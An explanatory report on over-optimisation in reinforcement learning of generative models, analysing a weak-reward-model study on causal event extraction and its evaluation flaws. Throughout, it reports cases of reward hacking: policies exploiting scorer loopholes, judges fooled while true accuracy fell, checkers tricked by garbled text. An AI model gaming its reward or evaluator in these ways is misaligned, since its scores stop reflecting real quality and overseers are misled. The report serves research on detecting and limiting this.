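# Using weak reward models to counter over-optimisation in generative models

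## What is over-optimisation, and what makes a reward model weak?

A generative model, such as a large language model, produces text or some other output in response to an input. Developers usually train one first on examples of good answers. Later, they score answers the model produces itself and adjust it towards those that score highly. The scores come from a reward model, which may be a second neural network or just a rule in code. No reward model measures exactly what the developers want, so if training optimises its scores hard enough, the answers can get worse while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The obvious remedy is a better reward model, but a weak one (small, trained with little compute, crude or often wrong) might also help limit the problem.

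### Training on answers and training on scores

In reinforcement learning, the generator is called a policy. For every input $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$. A language model builds $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from stored inputs, each with a reference answer that a person wrote or marked as correct. At each point in the reference answer, training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the next token, given the input and the preceding tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the answer. It reaches zero only when the policy puts all its probability on the stored wording, so putting probability on another answer with the same meaning does not lower the loss. The dataset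 can be modest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives about 10,000 examples for this stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT inherited.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using scores for its own outputs, so nobody has to write an ideal answer for it to reproduce. The policy samples several outputs for an input, and the reward model scores each one. An update then raises the probability of outputs that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The cycle repeats with new samples from the updated policy.

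A reward model is often a network trained on human comparisons. People look at two outputs for the same input and pick the better one. Training assumes that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the network's scores, and adjusts the network to make people's actual choices likely. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so researchers commonly report a reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that it puts in the right order. Other reward models are language models acting as judges, or programs such as unit tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every kind loses information: a learned network reduces many human considerations to one number, an AI judge adds its own biases, and a program that checks only the final answer ignores how the policy reached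 it.

Most of this training currently uses one of two algorithms, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps each update small by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of what the policy produced. It typically also trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also clips this ratio but needs no critic, because it samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares each output's score with the others.

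### The objective and its penalty

The true reward is the quality that the developers want. They cannot compute it for every output that a training run produces, so they optimise a proxy reward, the score from the reward model, and hope that the two rise together. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

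The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs. On its own, it would favour a policy that always gives the top-scoring output, whatever it is. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy before reinforcement learning began. This move is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between an output's log-probability under the new policy and under the old one, over outputs sampled from the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows quickly when the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one almost never produced. A reward model is least likely to have been trained on examples similar to those outputs.

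The coefficient $\beta$ determines the penalty for diverging from the starting policy. Suppose an input has only two possible outputs, A with proxy reward 0 and B with proxy reward 1, and the starting policy gives B one time in ten. A policy that gives B nine times in ten gains 0.8 in expected reward and diverges from the starting policy by about 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gain exceeds the penalty if $\beta$ is 0.4, but not if $\beta$ is 0.5. The calculation is the same whether B is a better answer or a mistake that scores well.

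So the penalty limits how far the model moves without indicating which direction is better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested it using a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. At any given divergence, runs with and without the penalty reached about the same gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still used the penalty in 2026, while many setups that train models to reason on checkable problems had switched it off.

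Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The system draws $n$ outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and only 5.9 for 1,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this bound to compare selection with training. Selection can make rare mistakes common, even though the original policy could have produced every output that best-of-n returns. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a mistake that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-n then returns that mistake for about 1.6% of inputs with 16 draws and about 63% with 1,000.

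### Learning the annotator's cuts, or learning the scorer's loophole

That last case is a small example of over-optimisation. Wahi gives a working test: from one step of optimisation to the next, the average proxy reward goes up while independently assessed quality goes down. This report also counts a milder form, in which true quality merely stalls. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An imperfect proxy does not always lead to over-optimisation, though. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, its scores are all wrong but it still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n picks the same output as it would with the true reward.

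Overfitting is a different failure that can look similar from outside. To show the difference, we can invent a team that wants a policy to extract cause and effect from sentences such as "Sales fell sharply last spring because the new factory opened late." One annotator marked all the reference answers. For this sentence, she gave the effect as "Sales fell sharply" and left out "last spring", but she kept similar phrases in other sentences, following no particular rule. Either choice is fine, because the boundaries of causes and effects are often unclear. In *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems*, da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2024) likewise note that a text in real data can have several valid annotations.

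Under supervised fine-tuning, a policy with enough parameters can overfit by memorising where she cut each training sentence. The loss falls towards zero, but the memorised cuts are useless on new sentences, and the policy may assign very high probability to boundaries that were arbitrary.

Now the team replaces the fixed answers with a learned scorer. Most valid causes in the scorer's training data happened to begin with "due to", and it gives a high score to almost any cause that begins that way. Sooner or later the policy produces such a cause by chance, and the update makes the phrase more likely. After many updates, the policy gives "due to the company" as the cause of everything. This is over-optimisation. The scorer's mistake is an exploitable error, meaning that it rewards a bad output and the policy can learn to trigger it.

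Testing on new sentences with reference answers would reveal the overfitted policy, because its score would drop. The same test would miss the over-optimised policy if the same scorer were used, since "due to the company" scores just as well on new sentences. Someone would have to judge its outputs another way. Lambert makes a similar distinction, in which an overfitted model does worse at the same task on new data, whereas an over-optimised model does improve at the proxy, but the proxy does not fully match the task.

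Real scorers have had loopholes of this sort. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gave apologies high scores, so the policy kept apologising and the training run collapsed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a milder case to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs for the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the mentions also spread to responses without the personality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent drifted towards busy, well-formatted behaviour. Its reward held at about 0.50 while exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%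 on held-out data.

The two failures overlap somewhat. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples. A reward model can also overfit its own training comparisons and pick up quirks that the policy may then exploit. The distinction still matters because the two failures need different fixes. A scorer that accepts several reasonable ways to cut a sentence would help with the annotator's arbitrary boundaries, but the policy could still exploit the "due to" loophole if the new scorer had it too.

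### Four meanings of "weak"

Researchers use "weak" for at least four properties of a reward model, and often do not say which they mean.

A reward model can be weak because it has low capacity or low accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a gold model with 6 billion. They excluded two smaller models that ranked outputs barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. "Small" in these experiments is relative to the gold model, since the 4-billion-parameter reward model in the later study is two-thirds the size of the gold model in the earlier one.

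A reward model may also be weak because it was trained on few labels, or on labels that a machine made. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size stayed close to chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons to learn from. Da Silva and colleagues use "weak" for a reward model that learned from human judgements on part of the data and from an earlier classifier's guesses on the rest.

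A crude metric may involve no learning. Suppose the reference cause in the invented sentence is "the new factory opened late". Exact match gives zero to both "because the new factory opened late" and "the new factory opened", although the first only adds a harmless "because" and the second loses the point by dropping "late". Token F1, a common measure of word overlap, balances the share of the output's words that are in the reference against the share of the reference's words that are in the output. It gives the first answer 0.91 and the second 0.89. A policy trained on either metric would get almost no signal about which answer is right.

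Finally, the scores may be noisy or biased, two different problems that often go by the same name. Noisy scores sometimes rank the worse of two outputs higher for no consistent reason. Aouad and colleagues added this kind of error to the training labels in some of their runs. Biased scores give some feature extra reward regardless of quality, as happened with the goblins, and a policy can learn to supply that feature.

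A reward model can be weak in one of these senses but not in others. Exact match is crude but has no noise. A very large network can be strongly biased, and a tiny one trained on good labels may judge a narrow task well. If a reward model trained on half the usual human labels produces a good extractor, that is little evidence of how a biased or random one would perform. Gao and colleagues suspected that size and data might be interchangeable, so that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, but they describe their support for this as weak. Pooling results across all four meanings would require much stronger evidence.

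Over-optimisation happens because the proxy and the true reward disagree somewhere that the policy can reach. Fewer parameters, fewer labels or a coarser rule ought to create more such places, so it is puzzling that a weak reward model could be a remedy. Aouad and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on fewer comparisons can support less divergence from the starting policy before over-optimisation becomes a risk. Yet da Silva and colleagues report that their weakly supervised reward model trained an extractor about as well as the fully supervised one, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes in a reward can help the policy that trains on it. The findings may concern different kinds of weakness or different failures. A reward can stop a policy from copying one annotator's cuts and still leave it free to write "due to the company". To counter over-optimisation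 itself, a weak reward model has to address the second failure, and it is not obvious how being wrong more often would help.

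## How did a weak reward model improve a causal event extractor?

In causal event extraction, a model reads a short passage and copies out the words that state a cause and the words that state its effect. In the earlier example, "Sales fell sharply last spring because the new factory opened late", the effect can include "last spring" or not, and the cause can include "because" or not. That makes four good extractions, but only one counts as correct under exact match.

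Da Silva and colleagues replaced exact match with a small classifier trained on human verdicts, and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They then tried to get the same result with fewer human verdicts, hence the "weak reward model" in their title. The extractor improved on most measures, but the size of the improvement is harder to judge because the same classifier produced both the reward and the main score.

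### A small classifier learns people's verdicts

The researchers built a web page that showed an annotator the source text, the reference answer and a model's extraction, and the annotator marked the extraction valid or invalid. The researchers then trained an evaluator to predict those verdicts from the same three texts, using DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, a small language model suited to classifying text. Larger versions of DeBERTa brought no significant improvement, so they kept the smallest, which left more memory for the extractor during training.

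The evaluator's verdicts matched people's on 94.08% of extractions from FLAN-T5, the model later trained with reinforcement learning. Exact match agreed with people on only 55.60% of those extractions. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model prompted to give verdicts, agreed with people 64.85% of the time, or 85.58% with self-consistency, which takes the majority of several sampled answers.

When the evaluator scored extractions from a different model, GPT-3.5, its agreement dropped to 86.26% and its error rate more than doubled, from about 6% to about 14%. Reinforcement learning also changes the kind of output that a reward model has to score, though probably by much less than switching models does.

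Da Silva and colleagues also trained versions of the evaluator with one input missing. Without the source text, agreement on FLAN-T5's extractions barely fell, to 92.51%. Without the reference answer, it fell to 65.03% on FLAN-T5's extractions and 35.98% on GPT-3.5's, which is worse than a coin toss. So the evaluator mostly compares two extractions leniently, and there is little sign that it could recognise a correct cause without a reference answer.

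This kind of reward needs a reference answer for every training input, so it can't be used to train on unannotated text. The researchers list this requirement as a limitation. But the reference probably also makes the reward harder to exploit in some ways. If a policy answered "due to the company" every time, that phrase would be compared with a different reference for each input. Earning high rewards this way would be much harder than with a scorer that rates the phrase highly whatever the input.

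The study uses three datasets. FCR has 19,892 training examples, with cause and effect spans of about ten or eleven words each. FinCausal, which comes from financial documents, has 3,397 examples and longer spans of 17 or 18 words. SCITE has only 1,078 examples, and its spans average two words, which leaves little room for disagreement about where a span starts or ends.

An evaluator can also work on a dataset that it never trained on. The one trained on FCR agreed with people on 96.86% of SCITE extractions and 92.04% of FinCausal extractions, slightly more than the 91.58% reached by the evaluator trained on FinCausal itself. The FinCausal evaluator transferred poorly to FCR, where it agreed with people on only 73.57% of extractions. One possible reason is that FCR is almost six times as large as FinCausal, although the datasets also differ in other ways. SCITE was too small to train a usable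 evaluator. Da Silva and colleagues therefore made the FCR evaluator the default scorer and the default reward model for all three datasets.

### Training against the evaluator, on a short leash

The policy, FLAN-T5-Large, was first fine-tuned with supervision on the reference answers for up to 20 passes over the data, stopping early if token F1 did not improve for five passes. At this stage it learned to write its answer as a single tagged string containing the cause, the effect and the relation between them.

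PPO then ran for one more pass. For each passage, the policy wrote a complete extraction, and the frozen evaluator compared it with the source and the reference and returned one score. The evaluator scored only finished extractions because a partial one can't be judged valid or invalid. The update combined the score with the usual KL penalty.

Training was fragile and, according to the researchers, highly sensitive to its settings. Some batches produced very high KL values, after which the model's weights could diverge to infinity or its output could stop being recognisable as tagged text. The researchers therefore skipped every batch with a KL value over 2. They acknowledge that this slows learning and may leave the policy stuck at a mediocre solution.

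The skipping rule roughly caps divergence, because training would discard most batches from a policy that had drifted well past a divergence of 2. If the value is in nats per output, the cap is close to the divergence of best-of-19 sampling by the formula given earlier. Over-optimisation usually shows up as a policy moves further from its start. These runs did not go far, so they could succeed without an especially robust reward model.

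The starting strength of the KL penalty also varied, from 0.4 on FCR to 0.2 on SCITE and 0.05 on FinCausal. The FinCausal policy was therefore freest to move away from its starting model, and its scores also changed most strangely.

### Replacing human labels with the classifier's guesses

The weak version aims to save on verdicts. It goes as follows:

1. Draw a random share of the human-labelled training data, such as 50%, and train an evaluator on it.
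2. Use this partial evaluator to label the remaining data as valid or invalid, ignoring the human labels there.
3. Within each predicted class, rank the examples by the partial evaluator's confidence and keep the top 75%.
4. Add the kept examples to the original share and train a new evaluator on the combined set.
5. Use the new evaluator as the reward model in PPO.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of procedure pseudo-labelling. With 50% of the human labels, the final training set is 87.5% of the original size, and 43% of it is machine-labelled. With 30% of the human labels, almost two-thirds of the final set is machine-labelled.

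As described, the filter in step 3 keeps the same fraction of valid and invalid examples, although Da Silva and colleagues write that it leaves equal numbers of each. If the partial evaluator marks 700 examples valid and 300 invalid, keeping 75% of each leaves 525 and 225, which is still a ratio of 70 to 30. The numbers would be equal only if the predictions were evenly split to begin with, or if some step missing from the description trimmed the larger class. Keeping the same fraction is still useful, because a single confidence threshold for both classes could remove most of the class that the evaluator finds harder.

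Confidence filtering removes only examples on which the partial evaluator is unsure, so it also keeps those that the evaluator confidently mislabels. Balance would not fix this problem. If the partial evaluator happened to learn from half the labels that a cause's last word can always be dropped, it would confidently label causes cut this way as valid, and the new evaluator would learn the same mistake from more examples.

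The reward model in this study is therefore only mildly weak. It is small and gets some of its labels from a machine, but the fully supervised version is quite accurate, and agreement with people fell only slightly when the researchers trained evaluators on smaller subsets. Weak supervision also reduces only the number of valid/invalid verdicts needed. The weak runs still need a reference answer for every passage, both for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward.

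### Scores on three datasets

The paper's main score, "Human Proximal", is the percentage of extractions that the FCR evaluator marks valid. The table lists it as "evaluator acceptance". The supervised policy's score is on the left of each arrow, and the score after PPO with the full reward model is on the right.

| Dataset | Exact match | Token F1, as printed | Evaluator acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
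| FCR | 54.13 → 55.58 | 80.96 → 81.23 | 64.42 → 68.29 |
| FinCausal | 66.61 → 64.74 | 78.52 → 88.64 | 81.12 → 84.40 |
| SCITE | 87.43 → 93.98 | 92.01 → 94.12 | 90.58 → 92.67 |

Scores rose in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was exact match on FinCausal, which fell by 1.87 points while token F1 rose by about ten. This could happen if the policy copied the annotator's exact boundaries slightly less often but came much closer when it missed. Rough arithmetic supports this explanation, because exact matches have an F1 of 100, so the remaining extractions must have averaged about 36 before PPO and 68 after it. The fall in exact match represents only about 15 of the 817 test passages and could easily be chance, but a ten-point rise in F1 could not.

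This is probably the best evidence in the study that a tolerant reward changed the extractor for the better. PPO never optimised token F1 directly, and the F1 calculation does not involve the evaluator. It also fits the idea that a tolerant reward frees a policy from one annotator's boundaries. (Whether such rewards really reduce overfitting is a separate question, and da Silva and colleagues do not compare scores on training and test passages, which would be the direct way to measure it.)

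Some of the printed F1 values cannot be right, however. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the output), so it cannot exceed the midpoint between them. The same limit holds when all three are averaged over many passages. Yet the supervised policy on FCR has a printed precision of 80.02, a recall of 80.48 and an F1 of 80.96. The supervised FinCausal row has the same problem.

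On FCR, the likely cause is that the recall and F1 columns were swapped. The harmonic mean of 80.02 and 80.96 is 80.49, almost exactly the 80.48 labelled recall. For the full reward model, the harmonic mean of 82.85 and 81.23 is 82.03, which matches the printed recall exactly. If so, F1 on FCR rose from 80.48 to 82.03, a larger gain than the printed columns suggest. On FinCausal, all three word-overlap scores rise by about ten points, so the conclusion there holds however the columns are labelled. The ACL Anthology lists no correction to the paper by da Silva and colleagues.

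The consistent improvements on SCITE are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper lists no test set for SCITE, and the percentages are consistent with scores on its 191 development examples. If so, the rise in evaluator acceptance from 90.58% to 92.67% would mean four more accepted extractions. Exact match rose more substantially, but boundary ambiguity matters least for two-word spans like SCITE's.

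Da Silva and colleagues' extractors also beat prompted versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by a wide margin. On FCR, the evaluator accepted 47.02% of GPT-3.5's extractions and 39.66% of GPT-4's. That comparison is now dated, and it may have been somewhat unfair because the evaluator was less reliable on GPT-3.5's outputs. *Causal Connections* (Gautam, Hamotskyi and Hänig, 2026) describes one team's entry in the 2026 FinCausal competition, where a language model graded answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 scored 4.76 in English without fine-tuning, while the team's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini scored 4.81, which tied for the top English score. The 2025 competition used exact match and semantic similarity, so the organisers have also moved to more tolerant scoring.

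### The runs with fewer labels

The weak runs all use FCR. The last column of the table below, which is not in the paper, is evaluator acceptance minus the "accepted but inexact" share that the paper reports. For the supervised policy and the full reward model, this calculation matches the paper's exact-match scores to the last digit.

| Reward model | Machine-made share of its labels | Evaluator acceptance | Accepted but inexact | Exact match |
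|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | – | 64.42 | 10.29 | 54.13 |
| Full, all human labels | 0% | 68.29 | 12.71 | 55.58 |
| Weak, 80% of human labels | 16% | 67.41 | 11.60 | 55.81 |
| Weak, 50% of human labels | 43% | 68.86 | 13.07 | 55.79 |
| Weak, 30% of human labels | 64% | 68.37 | 12.63 | 55.74 |

All four reward models seem to have worked about equally well. The 50% run scored highest, but its 0.57-point lead over the full reward model is too small to show that half the labels are better than all of them. That lead is about 14 extractions on FCR's 2,433 test passages, and the sampling error on each score is nearly a full point. The weak runs' scores also didn't rise steadily with the number of human labels, since the 80% run had the most and came last of the three. The 4.44-point gap between the supervised policy and the 50% run is too large for the choice of test passages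 alone to explain.

The policies trained with the full and 50% reward models may differ in style despite equal acceptance. The weak rows' F1 values agree with their precision and recall, so their columns do not seem to be swapped. With the other two rows corrected, the full reward model raised precision from 80.02 to 82.85 and left recall almost unchanged at 81.23. The 50% model instead left precision almost unchanged at 80.11 and raised recall from 80.96 to 84.18. The two policies' F1 scores are nearly the same, 82.03 and 82.09, but the weakly rewarded policy seems to copy out longer spans.

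That might be harmless, since some extra words, like the "because" in the example, do not matter. It might also be an early sign that the policy is learning to give overlong answers because the reward model rarely penalises them. The same pattern appears in the 30% run and, more mildly, in the 80% run, so it is probably not an accident of one run. Someone would have to read the extractions to know which explanation is right.

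Da Silva and colleagues also did not run PPO with an evaluator trained on half the human labels and no machine-made ones. Agreement with people hardly depended on the number of labels, so PPO might have worked just as well with the partial evaluator from step 1 as its reward model, and the machine-made labels might be unnecessary. They do not report how well each retrained evaluator agrees with people, which would show how weak these reward models were.

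### Grading a policy with its own reward model

The full reward model also scores the policies trained with it, so over-optimisation would raise their evaluator acceptance just as a real improvement would.

Evaluator mistakes could account for the entire measured gain on FCR, which is 3.87 points. Before PPO began, the evaluator's verdicts differed from human judgements on 5.92% of FLAN-T5's extractions. If it wrongly accepted 3% of extractions at that stage, and the policy learned to trigger such mistakes until they made up 7% of its output, the measured score would rise by 4 points with nothing else changing.

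The problem also affects the comparison between reward models. The researchers trained policies with two alternatives to their own evaluator: a model that checks whether the text entails the extraction, and a sentence-similarity score between the extraction and the reference. They then used their own evaluator to compare the policies, and the policy trained with it scored best on all three datasets. They did not try plain token F1 as a reward, which would have been the natural test of whether a learned reward was needed. Later extraction systems such as *EAGER* (2026) do reward partial overlap between spans.

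A model's reward can rise during training while an independent measure of its performance falls. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, with a language model judging whether each solution was correct. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate for answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while actual accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%.

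Unlike that judge, the extraction evaluator receives the correct answer. Da Silva and colleagues' test without the reference answer suggests how much this matters. Wang's result is therefore closer to a worst case for their evaluator than to a prediction of its performance.

The quality of the scorer matters as well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. They then regraded the answers with a panel of three stronger models. When the training checker was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, its scores climbed sharply while the panel's levelled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria that the checker had newly marked as met. With a checker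 that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the two scores rose together, and the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

With 94% agreement, the extraction evaluator would be close to the better checker. The tasks are too different for the percentages to transfer, but the comparison makes it more plausible that the gain is partly real than that it is wholly false. If a fifth of the extra acceptances on FCR were mistakes, the gain would shrink from 3.9 points to about 3.1.

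High agreement on a fixed set of outputs is still weak evidence about what happens in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared programs and models that check mathematical answers against a known solution. Fine-tuning one model to be a better checker improved its accuracy on fixed outputs but made it a worse reward, because the policy learned to fool it. The best policy trained with it averaged 55.6% on mathematics tests, against 57.3% with the original model. Simple patterns such as empty characters or garbled text could also fool the checkers that write out their reasoning.

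Checkers that output a verdict directly resisted these patterns much better, and Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained with one. The extraction evaluator is also a direct classifier, so its design seems harder to fool. It also compares outputs against a reference, and it agreed closely with people at the start. However, these advantages don't measure what the extraction policy learned.

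### How independent is the scorer in the weak runs?

The weak runs partly avoid the circularity because their policies were trained against one evaluator and scored by another. This makes them more informative than their place at the end of the paper suggests. If the 50% policy had learned only the quirks of its own reward model, the full evaluator should not have rewarded them. It accepted 68.86% of that policy's extractions, slightly more than it accepted from the policy trained against it.

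But the two evaluators are closely related. They share an architecture, and all the human labels used to train the weak one were also used to train the full one. The remaining labels came from a classifier trained on that same subset. If training on half the labels leads an evaluator to make a mistake, training on all of them may well do the same.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of problem in machine translation. It used an automatic quality metric to select one of 20 candidate translations produced by a system. As expected, that metric then overrated the selected translation. Related metrics also overrated it, though by less. For example, selecting with the metric BLEURT distorted the scores of COMET, another metric whose scores correlate strongly with BLEURT's. Switching to a model closely related to the reward model reduces the bias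 but does not remove it.

A judge's bias can be larger when the reward came from a related model than when it came from the judge itself. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored answers to health questions from several trained policies, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family, regraded the same answers. The score of a policy trained with rewards from GPT-4o fell from 33.54 to 28.47. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini's own verdicts fell less, from 33.89 to 30.80. A general difference in strictness does not explain these drops well, because a policy trained with a DeepSeek model's verdicts lost less than a point.

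Exact match is a cruder check, but it uses no learned scorer. If the subtraction in the table above is sound, all three weak runs gained about 1.6 or 1.7 points of exact match over the supervised policy, and the run with the full reward model gained 1.45. So somewhat more than a third of the improvement on FCR comes from extractions that now match the annotator's word for word. The rest comes from inexact extractions, and the only evidence that these are valid is that the evaluator accepts them. The subtraction assumes that the evaluator accepts every exact match and that both scores count whole extractions. At least one of those assumptions fails on SCITE, because the exact-match score is higher than the acceptance rate.

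Even a gain of 1.7 points is only about 40 passages on FCR's test set. It supports a small real improvement but doesn't show whether the longer, inexact spans are good.

### Tests that would settle the matter

People judged the extractors' outputs only before reinforcement learning. The caption of the main results table mentions human evaluation, but the column it describes contains the evaluator's judgements. The lack of human evaluation after reinforcement learning is the most important omission, since a sample of new human judgements would test the central claim directly.

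The omission is more serious because the evaluator stayed fixed throughout training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a mismatch between the outputs a reward model was trained on and those it later scores. The mismatch grows as the policy changes, so the paper proposes retraining the reward model on reweighted data along the way. Da Silva and colleagues' KL limits should have kept the mismatch small, but their evaluator's poorer agreement on GPT-3.5's extractions shows that it is sensitive to where its inputs come from.

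They also report one score per setting, with no repeats from different random seeds. The method's developers call it highly sensitive, so chance in a single run could change the order of the 30%, 50% and 80% versions. This makes the differences between the weak runs nearly impossible to interpret and adds doubt about the smaller gains over supervised fine-tuning.

The paper also doesn't include training curves that compare the reward with an independent measure, which would show any over-optimisation as it developed. *SeekJudge* (2026) made such a comparison for agents that operate desktop software, judging each attempt with both the reward model and a rule-based check of the result. With one reward model, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the reward model and by 5.1 according to the check. With another, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5. Judged by the final reward alone, the first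 reward model would have looked more than twice as good as the second, although it produced the smaller improvement on the check.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers a policy produced during a training run was correct. The average reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy, which is good evidence that the policy had not learned to inflate the reward. Event extraction has no answer key that settles validity as clearly, so a comparable test would need people to label samples from several points in training.

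The study's transfer results show that an evaluator trained on one dataset can assess extractions from another. But each extractor was tested only on passages from the dataset it was trained on, so the study still provides no evidence on whether reinforcement learning made the extractor more robust to unfamiliar text, even though the paper's title includes the word "robust".

The missing human check would have taken fairly little work on FCR. More than half of the extractions match the reference exactly, so annotators could skip them. They could also skip every passage on which the supervised and reinforced policies gave the same answer, and judge the rest without knowing which policy produced each extraction.

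## Why might a weak reward overfit less than reference answers?

The causal event extractor seems to have improved when it was trained on a tolerant evaluator's verdicts instead of the annotator's exact spans. One possible reason is that verdicts carry less information than reference answers, and a policy can't memorise details that its training signal doesn't contain. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make this argument in terms of bits in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It plausibly explains why models memorise less under reinforcement learning, but it gives little reason to prefer a weak reward to an accurate one.

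### Counting the bits

Recording an outcome to which a model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a policy gives each token of a 100-token reference answer a probability of one half, each token takes one bit and the whole answer takes 100. Supervised fine-tuning reaches zero loss only if the policy learns all 100 bits. Some of those bits concern the method and others the writer's phrasing, but the loss weights them equally.

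In reinforcement learning the outputs come from the policy itself, so without rewards they give no indication of which outputs are good. If every reward is 0 or 1, and a share $p$ of outputs earns a 1, then $k$ outputs supply at most

$$k\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]\;\le\;k\ \text{bits}.$$

Four outputs with a 75% pass rate supply about 3.2 bits. Three passes over the data, with fresh outputs each time, supply about 10.

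This limit is the same for a perfect answer key and a poor classifier, so the argument favours rewards that carry little information, whether they are weak or accurate. It also fails for rewards that can take many values, such as similarity scores.

The advantage shrinks when the references are short. The sentence about falling sales has four good extractions. If the policy splits its probability evenly among them, recording the annotator's choice takes only 2 bits, and eight verdicts could supply more. For extraction, the content of the bits matters more than their number.

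### What resampling cancels

The annotator left "last spring" out of the effect. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy includes it, and suppose that one adjustable number, the log-odds of including the phrase, controls $q$. The average push on that number is

$$\text{supervised: } -q \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } q(1-q)\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}),$$

where $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of extractions with and without the phrase that earn a reward of 1. Supervised fine-tuning pushes until the policy never includes the phrase. If the evaluator accepts both versions equally often, the reward exerts no push on average. One batch may favour the phrase by luck, but the next is as likely to favour leaving it out. Morris and colleagues make the same point more generally: over repeated sampling, features related to the reward accumulate and unrelated variation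 cancels.

Exact match, used as a reward, also gives one bit per output. But it never rewards an extraction that contains "last spring", so $a_{\text{with}}$ is zero and, on average, training always pushes the model towards the annotator's choice to leave the phrase out. Giving only one bit per output might slow the overfitting, but removing this pressure requires a reward that accepts extractions with or without the phrase.

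Resampling can't cancel a consistent bias, though. With the scorer that overrates causes beginning with "due to", the formula steadily pushes the model towards that phrase.

### How much do the two methods memorise?

Morris and colleagues reasoned that if reinforcement learning needs fewer bits, it should still work when training can change very few parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, using a method that can train as few as one parameter. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. With 120, they reached 95% and 84% respectively.

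The gap fits the argument, but some of the gain may be superficial. The paper also reports a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from earlier work with a different set-up, so part of the 15-point gain may come from learning how to present answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly needed a change of style, such as longer solutions. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about overfitting, because it measures how well the methods learn with tiny updates.

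Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured memorisation more directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained the same adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. On three-digit addition, at equal accuracy, the supervised version stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO version. They also planted secret numbers in some of the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none.

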